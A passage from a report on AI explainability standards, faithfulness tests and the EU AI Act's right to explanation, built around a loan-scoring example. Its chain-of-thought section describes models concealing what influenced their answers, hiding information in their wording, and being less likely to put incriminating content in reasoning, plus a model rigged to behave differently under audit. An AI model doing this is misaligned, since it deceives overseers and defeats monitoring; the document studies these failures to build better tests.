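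| Typical | Typical | 50 |
| The applicant's | Typical | 70 |
| Typical | The applicant's | 40 |
| The applicant's | The applicant's | 65 |

The applicant's score is 15 points above the base score of 50. Income's contribution to those 15 points depends on which feature the firm adds first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Income contributes | Debts contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
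| Income first, then debts | 70 − 50 = 20 | 65 − 70 = −5 |
| Debts first, then income | 65 − 40 = 25 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | 22.5 | −7.5 |

The contributions, 22.5 for income and −7.5 for debts, add up to 15, the difference to explain. The separate effects, 20 for income and −10 for debts, add up to only 10. The other 5 points arise because this model gives a high income more weight when debts are high. The Shapley formula splits these points equally, adding 2.5 to each feature's contribution.

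For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features take the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each share is one half, as in the table. Each added feature doubles the number of scores needed. A single application needs four scores with two features and more than a million with 20, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

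The applicant learns from the result that their income raised the score, their debts lowered it, and income had about three times as much effect. They do not learn how the score would change if their income or debts changed. The first table shows that someone with this income and typical debts scores 70, so the bank would still refuse the loan if the applicant brought their debts down to the typical level. An applicant who expected to recover the full 7.5 points would wrongly predict a score of 72.5 and a loan. The 7.5 is an average over two orders, and only one of them, in which debts lower the score by 5 points, starts from the applicant's real income.

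The values also depend on the default. Suppose the firm compares the applicant with typical approved borrowers, who earn €3,200, owe €2,000 and score 75. The applicant's income with those borrowers' debts gives a score of 72, and the applicant's debts with their income give 66. Income now contributes −2 and debts −8, which accounts for the 10-point gap between their score of 75 and the applicant's 65. Income has changed from a large advantage to a slight disadvantage, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations are correct, but the second better answers the question "Why did others get the loan when I didn't?" A bank that reports Shapley values without naming the default gives an incomplete explanation.

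Neither calculation shows whether the model is right to penalise debts this much, or why the bank requires 72 points. A counterfactual is often more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do. It states that a different input would have led to a different decision, for example "With debts of €2,000, you would have received this loan". Phillips and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation often gives only one such change, although many may exist. This applicant might also have got a smaller loan immediately, because it would need only 60 points. If the bank mentions only the debts, the applicant could spend years reducing them instead.

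### Over-interpretation and persuasion

ISO/IEC TS 6254 has an annex on concerns and limitations, which the March 2025 draft groups into human cognitive biases, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and communication problems. The headings on cognitive biases include confirmation bias, over-interpretation and misinterpretation.

Over-interpretation means reading more into an explanation than it supports. The applicant would be over-interpreting if they treated −7.5 as the reward for paying off debts, as would an officer who concluded from one application's figures that income matters three times as much as debts for everybody. The annex also has a heading "Abhor a vacuum", which presumably refers to people filling gaps with guesses. For example, a refused applicant who learns nothing about the role of their address may assume that it counted against them.

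Excessive persuasion is a different problem, because whoever chooses the explanation may benefit from it. Suppose the bank adds a neat chart with figures to two decimal places to every refusal, and requests for a review fall by half. The chart may have helped people see that their refusals were correct, or it may have discouraged people who had good grounds for a review. ISO/IEC have a separate heading for how persuasion interacts with expertise, and applicants are less able than engineers to notice that a precise figure rests on an arbitrary default.

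This fits awkwardly with one of the objectives that ISO/IEC list for explainability, "strengthening the confidence in the system". An explanation that increases confidence in a wrong decision does harm, especially when an officer is already inclined to accept the machine's recommendation. A better objective would be to make people more confident in correct decisions and less confident in wrong ones.

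### NIST's four principles

In September 2021, the US agency NIST published an account of explainable AI by Phillips and colleagues. They propose four principles for systems that are intended or required to be explainable, and accept that other systems may not need explanations.

| Principle | What the system has to do | How the loan system could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | It prints only "declined" |
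| Meaningful | Give explanations that the intended recipients understand | It sends applicants "debts: −7.5" without a key |
| Explanation accuracy | Correctly reflect the reason for the output, or the process | It blames debts when the round income caused the refusal |
| Knowledge limits | Operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and when confident enough | It scores a mortgage, although the firm built it for personal loans |

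NIST's third principle, accuracy, differs most from TS 6254. A justification that the system never used counts as a reason under the ISO/IEC definition, but it would normally fail NIST's test of accuracy. The principle allows short, simplified explanations as long as they are true of the system. A neuroscience professor, for example, can describe a finding differently to a colleague and to a friend without misleading either.

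NIST also counts documentation about a system's design and data as a kind of explanation, whereas ISO/IEC treat transparency as separate from explainability. The ISO/IEC definition has no counterpart to NIST's fourth principle. Phillips and colleagues illustrate this principle with a bird classifier that is given a picture of an apple and returns a message that it can't find a bird. The loan system could likewise return "no score" for a mortgage and pass the application to an officer. This would probably protect applicants more than a good explanation of a meaningless score.

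*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips et al., 2021) distinguishes explanations by how much the recipient can interact with them. Most methods at the time produced a fixed answer, and Phillips and colleagues knew of none that allowed a real conversation, in which the system also asks questions. Chatbots built on language models can now hold such a conversation, but a chatbot's fluent explanation of why an application was refused may have no connection with the model that scored the application.

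Phillips and colleagues also apply the principles to people, and conclude that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. They cite research that found that most types of explanation forensic scientists gave to juries were misleading or likely to confuse. So a bank that replaced the model with loan officers would not necessarily give applicants truer reasons. This is a fair argument against holding machines to a standard that nobody meets, but it doesn't excuse a bad explanation from a system that decides thousands of cases in the same way.

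### IEEE's guide and unfinished standard

IEEE has two documents on explainability, apart from its transparency standard 7001. One of them, IEEE 2894, approved in February 2024, is a guide to building and managing machine-learning models with explainability methods (IEEE, 2024). It covers definitions, the types of method, the situations that suit each type, and how to evaluate performance.

The other document, P2976, is potentially more demanding. It would set mandatory and optional requirements for a system to be recognised as explainable, and would distinguish partially explainable systems from fully or strongly explainable ones. Unlike a guide, it could give a buyer requirements to put in a contract. But it is still a project. IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021) authorised the work until the end of 2025, and IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025) proposed extending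 it to the end of 2027. The page for IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) shows the new title and scope, with approval on 4 November 2025. If a supplier claims in 2026 to conform to "IEEE 2976", the claim therefore refers to an unpublished draft.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

None of these documents gives an applicant a right to anything. Article 86 of the EU AI Act does. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if three conditions hold:

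- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation has to cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bank might tell the loan applicant that a model calculated a score, that an officer confirmed the refusal, and that the decision depended on the applicant's debts. The bank has the duty to explain, although the software firm may be the only one that can find out what determined the score. A bank that buys an opaque model should therefore use the contract to require the firm to help with explanations.

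Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The main overlap is with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to information about automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman was refused a phone contract because an algorithm had rated her as financially unreliable, and the company would not explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other reasons. The EU Court of Justice required an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Refusals with no human involvement will probably fall under the GDPR, leaving Article 86 to cover cases where an officer makes the decision after seeing the score.

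BEUC argues that the court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, so that an explanation would have to give consumers enough information to recognise a breach of the Act and complain about it. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. Reading the shared word the same way in both places is reasonable, but BEUC's proposed requirements go well beyond the text. A right to learn the "main elements" of a decision doesn't obviously include learning whether the firm validated its training data.

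It is also unclear when the right begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original Act's date, 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the delay doesn't cover it. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III. A bank could argue that no applicant can use Article 86 until those rules apply.

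The European draft standards are not designed to implement this right. The three parts of prEN 18229 support Articles 12 to 14, which call for logs, instructions and oversight. Those articles also require that deployers and overseers be able to interpret a system's output, which is less demanding than explaining it. An officer who knows that a score of 54 is a rank, not a percentage, can interpret it without knowing why the model gave 54. The drafts can therefore support those articles without requiring anyone to explain a decision to an applicant, and following them would not show that a bank had complied with Article 86. The Act itself gives a standards committee little guidance. *In Terms of Explainability*, a 2026 paper on systems that explain themselves, cites an analysis that found the Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability.

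### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the use of black-box models. According to Phillips and colleagues, she recommends against using one for high-stakes decisions unless somebody can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate.

One argument against explaining an opaque model afterwards is that a simple post hoc model only approximates the original. If it matched the original in every case, the bank could use it instead. Where the two differ, some applicants will receive wrong reasons, and the bank may not know which applicants are affected. A points table avoids this problem because the table is both the model and the explanation.

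The argument is strong for the loan system. The model has only three inputs, so it is hard to see what it gains from millions of parameters. With a points table, an applicant could add up their own points, and an engineer would notice a penalty for an income of exactly €2,000 by reading the table.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are generally less accurate, and Phillips and colleagues list improved decision trees and rule lists that often do better than the basic versions. But where there is a loss of accuracy, it can matter. In the firm's test, the opaque model wrongly declined 1,800 of 9,000 good borrowers, including 126 of 360 tenants. Suppose a points table wrongly declines 1,890, including the same 126 tenants. Because staff can read the table, they find and remove a rule that hurts tenants, which reduces the number of tenants declined to 72. The table is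 now fairer to tenants, but it still declines 1,836 good borrowers, 36 more than the opaque model. If it had started with fewer than 54 extra refusals, removing the rule would have left it declining fewer tenants and fewer good borrowers overall than the opaque model.

Rudin's condition is also difficult to apply as written. To prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, the firm would have to rule out every possible points table, decision tree and list of rules. A committee could instead require something a tester can check, such as having the firm build at least one interpretable model, test both models on the same past loans and report the difference in accuracy. A firm might still build a poor interpretable model on purpose, so the committee would need to let an outsider try to improve it.

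A model that people can read may still be hard to understand. A decision tree with 2,000 branches can be read one branch at a time, but nobody can keep all of it in mind. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the full version overloaded them.

The argument is weakest for tasks that involve free text or images, where there may be no short list of meaningful inputs to put in a table. Nobody can currently replace the language model behind the loan chatbot with a points table. The bank can still limit the chatbot to helping applicants fill in the form, and use a points table to make the decision.

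## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

A letter refusing an application can give a reason that had little to do with the decision, or it can give the real reason in a form the applicant can't use. Researchers call the match between an explanation and what the system did *faithfulness*. Usefulness to the audience is a separate property, so a single score for "explanation quality" can hide a failure in either one. A clear letter that gives the wrong reason can do more harm than a confusing one, because the applicant will act on that reason.

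### Removing what the explanation names

Many tests of faithfulness remove the factors that an explanation calls important and measure how far the output moves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight tests, including one from 2020 called *comprehensiveness*:

C = s(x) − s(x without R)

Here x is the application, R is the set of factors named in the explanation, and s measures how strongly the model supports the decision it made. A large C means the decision depended on those factors.

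The faulty loan model marks down incomes of exactly €2,000. An applicant with that income and debts of €9,000 scores 48, 12 points below the cut-off of 60. Let s be this shortfall. The model needs a number in every field, so the tester "removes" a factor by replacing it with a typical value, here €2,200 for income and €4,000 for debts.

| Reason in the letter | Replacement | New score | New shortfall | C |
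| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debts | €9,000 becomes €4,000 | 52 | 8 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Income | €2,000 becomes €2,200 | 66 | −6 | 12 − (−6) = 18 |

Replacing the income changes the score more than four times as much as replacing the debts does, and it reverses the decision. The debts may be a fair justification for the refusal, but the refusal was based mostly on the income.

A companion test, *sufficiency*, keeps only the named factors and replaces everything else. If support for the decision hardly falls, those factors were enough to produce it. Keeping the applicant's income but substituting typical debts reduces the shortfall from 12 points to 8, so the income alone still leads to a refusal.

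### How altered inputs mislead

The result depends on the replacement value. Many people round their income, so the bank's typical applicant might earn exactly €2,000. Replacing €2,000 with €2,000 would change nothing, so C would be 0 and the test would miss the faulty rule. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement value.

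Replacement can also create inputs unlike those in the training data. If the tester sets the income to zero, the model scores someone with no income and €9,000 of debts, and the training data may include hardly any such people. The score might change because the application is unusual rather than because income mattered.

Researchers have proposed several fixes for this problem. A 2019 test called ROAR retrains the model on data without the removed information, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. But the retrained model isn't the one that refused the applicant. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values instead. Work on ROAD also found that the shape of the area removed from an image could reveal the answer. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists other fixes and adds one that generates a new input without the content in question.

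The older tests can still give misleading results. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that they often distinguish poorly between valid explanations of image classifiers and random ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites a deliberately wrong method, Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods on existing tests.

A dishonest supplier could also exploit tests that use unrealistic inputs. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) cites an attack in which researchers changed how a model behaved on such inputs to hide what it relied on for real ones. A loan system could similarly use an applicant's district in real cases but ignore it in the unrealistic ones a tester creates. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing pairs of real applications that differ in only one or two respects.

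### Randomisation and behavioural accuracy

A randomisation check tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The tester scrambles what the model has learned and runs the explanation method again. If the letters still give debts as the reason when the scores are random, the explanations can't reflect what the model does. A 2018 study by Adebayo and others, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), found that some methods gave similar explanations for a trained model and a randomised one. A method whose output changes with the model passes the check but may still describe the model wrongly.

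The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines a different measure, *behavioural accuracy*, as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Suppose the bank tells applicants that it refuses anyone with debts above €8,000. A tester applies this rule to 1,000 past applications and it gives the same decision as the system in 850 of them, so the behavioural accuracy is 85%.

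The 85% match should be compared with what guessing would achieve. If the system approves 60% of applications, always guessing "approved" would be right 60% of the time. The rule does better, but its match with the decisions doesn't show that the system uses it. People with large debts may also have low incomes, and the model may be using only income. A justification can therefore score well on behavioural accuracy. The measure needs no artificial inputs, but it works best alongside a removal test, which can expose a rule that matches the decisions without causing them.

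### Different methods, different reasons

Two methods can give different explanations of the same decision even if both work correctly. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from US credit law, which requires lenders to tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The lender can list only two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

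| How the lender chooses | Values | Reasons in the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest Shapley contributions | History 2, credit use 2, missed payments 3, inquiries 2.5 | Missed payments and inquiries |
| Largest effect of changing one factor alone | History 4, credit use 4, missed payments 3, inquiries 2.5 | Short history and heavy credit use |
| Largest effect of changing two factors together | Best pair 7 | Missed payments, and either short history or heavy credit use |

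Shanklin and colleagues compare the first two rules, and the third follows from the same numbers. If the credit-use figure is a clerical error, correcting it would remove 4 points, but an applicant who receives the Shapley letter has no reason to check it. Changing factors one at a time can also miss causes. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the method attributes the penalty to neither.

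US rules require the reasons in a rejection notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the official guidance prescribes no single way of selecting them. One example in the guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues favour this kind of comparison because it shows where the application fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices that allows it, though their own illustration used a more favourable profile.

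*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more. This helps practitioners, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

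Faithfulness tests also disagree, so choosing the method with the best score doesn't solve the problem either. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third test can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Some tests favour a method by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that if a test checks whether the contributions add up to the change in the output, every method that guarantees this, such as Shapley values, passes trivially.

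Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until people decide, for each use, what the explanation claims. For example, "these factors contributed most" and "changing these factors would help you most" are different claims, and each needs its own test. This approach is more convincing than looking for one correct score. A supplier who reports "92% faithful" tells the buyer very little without naming the claim and the test.

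### Predicting the system from its explanation

The draft of TS 6254 also defines *simulatability* as people's ability to process the information they receive and apply the criteria in their heads to get the output. To test it, the bank could ask the applicant with the round income whether the system would approve the same loan if their debts were €4,000. Someone who had read the letter about debts would probably say yes, but the system would still refuse the loan, with a score of 52.

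Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a score. Predictors see a question and the system's answer, then guess its answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct guesses, the score is

(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

If the explanation raises the share of correct guesses from 70% to 79%, that is 9 of the 30 percentage points left to gain, so the score is 0.3.

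The study tested 18 language models that explained their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The explanations corrected between 11% and about 37% of the wrong guesses, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

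But 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

The study used five AI models as predictors, and these can process more detail than a loan applicant can. Their scores are therefore good evidence that an explanation contains information, but weak evidence that applicants could use it.

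Simulatability also mixes the two questions, because a low score may mean either that the explanation was false or that readers didn't understand it. If a removal test shows that the explanation was faithful, the bank should rewrite the letter. Rewording an unfaithful explanation more clearly would only make the false reason more convincing.

### Better decisions or more trust

An explanation can help people predict a system without helping them decide when to overrule it. Suppose the bank gives loan officers 200 recommendations, half of them with explanations, and records how often they accept those with and without explanations. The results below are invented.

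| | Accept correct recommendations | Accept wrong recommendations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanation | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| With explanation | 88% | 62% | 26 points |

If 90% of the recommendations are correct, the officers' share of right decisions rises from 77% to about 83%, even though they have become slightly worse at distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. The share rises because they accept more recommendations of both kinds. A notice telling them to trust the system could have had the same effect, so the rise does not prove that explanations improve decisions, though the bank might report it that way. If only half of the recommendations were correct, the explanations would reduce the share of right decisions from 65% to 63%.

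A useful trial therefore reports separately how often officers accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, and it includes enough wrong recommendations to measure the second rate. It should also give one group a plausible but false explanation. If these officers trust the system as much as those given the true one, the explanation is persuading them without informing them. Asking officers how much they like the explanations can't reveal this and may hide it, because people with automation bias experience it as confidence.

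### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. This text may be only a justification for an answer that the model reached in some other way, even though it looks like a rationale because it comes before the answer.

Researchers can test for this by planting a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice questions in two steps:

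1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D", and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
2. Another model judged whether the written reasoning described the hint's influence. Repeating the hint was not enough.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. Other hints gave much lower rates. When a black square marked the hinted answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned its influence 25% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the rate was near zero for all the models.

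The method has some noise. Models switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hints in 1% to 5% of cases, whereas the hints typically caused switches in 10% to 30%. So in a few of the apparent failures, the hint may not have influenced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly objects that a model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs, so a tester should not rely on a single run.

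Later work found that models acknowledge a hint's influence much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) studied 10,506 cases in which 12 models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer, but someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hint-influenced cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), which used a rougher keyword count, found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of answers. A bank that shows applicants only a chatbot's final answer therefore shows them the less informative text.

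The hints in these studies were in the question. Agents often get information from other software, and models disclose the influence of that information less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of the user's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or a tool's output. Some of these signs were plain summaries, and others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer the preference.

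When the same text came from a tool, all 15 models less often stated that they were tailoring their answer. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference. Suppose an agent that drafts loan decisions finds an email in which the branch manager complains about restaurants. If the agent then recommends refusing a loan to a restaurant owner, its written reasoning may well discuss only cash flow.

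Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the disclosure gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In several of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about the user's message. The exact rates also depend on the judge. A second AI judge found more disclosure in every model but the same main pattern.

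Gema and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning helps a monitor notice that a model has followed a preference. Their stronger monitor, an AI model, ranked a tailored transcript above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer added one to two points when the preference was in the user's message, but gave no detectable gain when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more in all conditions.

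Hint tests detect only reasoning that a model constructs around an answer it has already reached. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other possible failures. In the first, the model needs the extra computing steps that writing provides, but the words don't reflect the computation. To detect this, testers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. In the second, the model hides information in its choice of words. Testers can look for this by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether performance drops. By October 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported a full set of such tests.

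The evidence may also go out of date with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates between input and output. This could show what information the model used, even when its text doesn't mention it. The best evidence comes from changing an activation and observing the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a component that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead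 of "Austin". If their interpretation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed that way.

The method took a lot of human work for each question. The researchers also identified the components in a more readable substitute, which they had trained to imitate the original model. The final check used the original model's answer, so it didn't depend entirely on the substitute, but parts of the substitute may not correspond to anything in the original. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the maps of influence produced by such methods are incomplete explanations and can be wrong about how strongly one part affects another.

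Another method takes fewer resources and turns activations directly into English. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how the company trains one copy of its Claude model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate. In the models tested, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations at a single layer.

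Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without being true. Similarly, a case number lets a clerk find the right loan file but doesn't describe its contents. However, Anthropic's researchers confirmed some findings by other means. When a description suggested that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", they changed the word to "mouse" in the description and used the difference between the two versions to alter the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Other descriptions led them to faulty training data that had made a model treat an English speaker as Russian. The method is useful for finding leads, but each one needs to be checked separately.

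When a method finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the method may have missed something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These models can fail to report a concept that a simple statistical test finds in the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) found that the confidence such models express in writing is a poor indicator of whether they are right. If a supplier reports that it looked inside its loan model and found no sign of the applicant's nationality, the bank should ask whether the same method finds nationality in a model that is known to use it.

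### What a standard could require

A committee could write a verifiable requirement for a particular use by naming a test, an audience and a threshold. The test could follow *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which calls an explanation faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance, and requires the changes to be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. The clauses for letters that refuse a personal loan might look like this.

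| | Is it true? | Is it useful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Replace the named factors with values typical of applicants just above the cut-off | Ask readers to predict the decision on ten slightly changed applications |
| Sample | 1,000 real refusals | 200 adults with no financial training, half of whom see the letter and half only the decision |
| Threshold | The change closes at least three-quarters of the shortfall in 95% of cases | The letter closes at least a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction |

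With the replacement values used earlier, a letter that attributes the round-income refusal to debts would close only 4 of the 12 points, so that case would fail. For the second test, suppose readers predict 60% of decisions correctly without the letter and 72% with it. The letter closes 12 of the 40 points between 60% and a perfect score, or 30%, which is above the threshold. But each group makes only 1,000 predictions, so the 12-point gain has a margin of error of at least four points. The true share closed could be as low as 20%, and a supplier would need a larger sample to pass convincingly.

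These thresholds are arbitrary, and a real committee would have to justify its own by the harm that a wrong letter does. It would also have to accept that suppliers will design their letters to pass. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test open in their own proposals, both for this reason and to allow for better methods. Their approach suits language models, where the tests are still changing, but it makes suppliers harder to compare. A fixed test suits loan models with a few numerical inputs much better, because a tester can replace each input separately and most of the known problems have known remedies.

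For an agent that recommends loan decisions, a committee could require the supplier to report the results of all three tests of written reasoning, with hints planted in tool results as well as in messages. It would be too early to set a pass mark that lets a supplier present the written reasoning as the agent's real reasons. A requirement on the decisions themselves would be firmer. The tester could plant the manager's email about restaurants in one of two otherwise identical files, repeat this for several hundred pairs, and fail the system if its recommendations differ within pairs more often than between two runs on the same file. This would protect the restaurant owner whether or not the agent mentions the email.

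## How the drafts were written and where they stand

A committee has to approve a requirement with a test, an audience and a threshold before any supplier can claim to meet it, and approval is slow. By December 2026, ISO and IEC had published a document on each of controllability, transparency and explainability, but JTC 21 had not finished its drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight, which are meant to support the AI Act. The table gives the latest recorded stage of each document.

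| Property | Document | Type | Stage | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical Report | Published | 2020 |
| All three | ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | Published, with two amendments in development | 2022 |
| Control and transparency | ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | Published 2023, now under revision | July 2026 |
| Controllability | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical Specification | Published | April 2024 |
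| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance | In development, after a vote that closed in February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Human oversight | CEN-CENELEC prEN 18229-3 | Draft for the AI Act | Enquiry closed in Germany | 7 October 2026 |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 12792 | Taxonomy | Published, also as a European Standard | 2025 |
| Transparency | CEN-CENELEC prEN 18229-2 | Draft for the AI Act | In development | October 2026 |
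| Transparency | IEEE 7001 | Standard | Published 2021, still current | August 2026 |
| Transparency | IEEE P8000.1 | Draft standard | First draft approved | April 2026 |
| Transparency | DIN specification on transparency requirements | National specification | Published | August 2026 |
| Transparency | NIST "zero draft" on documentation | Preliminary text | Outline published | 2025 |
| Transparency | GB 45438, China | Mandatory national standard | In force | September 2025 |
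| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft International Standard, parallel European project | In development | July 2026 |
| Logging | CEN-CENELEC prEN 18229-1 | Draft for the AI Act | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Explainability | ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Technical Specification | Published | 2025 |
| Explainability | IEEE 2894 | Guide | Approved | February 2024 |
| Explainability | IEEE P2976 | Draft standard | New title and scope approved | November 2025 |
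| Explainability | NIST's four principles | Report | Published | September 2021 |
| Transparency and explainability | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework | Published | 2023 |

Portail Qualité issued the newest official list for the ISO/IEC and European rows in July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one of the standards for the AI Act, on quality management, as published.

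### From one European draft to three

In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The final text appeared in the *Official Journal* in July 2024, only nine months before the deadline, which the drafters missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request with a new deadline of August, which they also missed.

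The European Commission's *General FAQ* shows that the request treats logging, transparency and human oversight as separate items. JTC 21 put all three into one document, prEN 18229-1, and planned a second part on accuracy and robustness. ISS (2025), the Serbian standards body, records a comment period on the combined part that closed in November 2024. Combining the three subjects made some sense, because the log should record an officer's override and the instructions should explain how to use the override. But it also meant that the slowest subject would delay the other two.

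In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures that let an AI standard skip its formal vote after a positive enquiry and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. A small group can write faster, but fewer people shape the text before the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* called the standards "long-overdue", and CEN-CENELEC's *Business sectors* set out a plan to have them ready for enquiry in early 2026.

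The combined draft nearly kept to that plan. ETUC reported that members received a revised version in December 2025, with the editor's answers to their comments. They had until 4 January to ask the working group to reconsider an answer. A deadline just after the Christmas holidays is hard for everyone, especially an organisation with one part-time expert. The group dealt with the requests on 7 and 9 January before sending the text to the Commission.

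JTC 21 then divided the draft. On 11 March 2026 ISS registered a Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight", which presumably left only logging in Part 1. By 29 May, when DIN began its own project on Part 3, that part covered only human oversight. The division brought the documents back into line with the Commission's request. JTC 21 probably also wanted to send logging to enquiry without waiting for the rest, since logging had an advanced ISO/IEC draft to build on.

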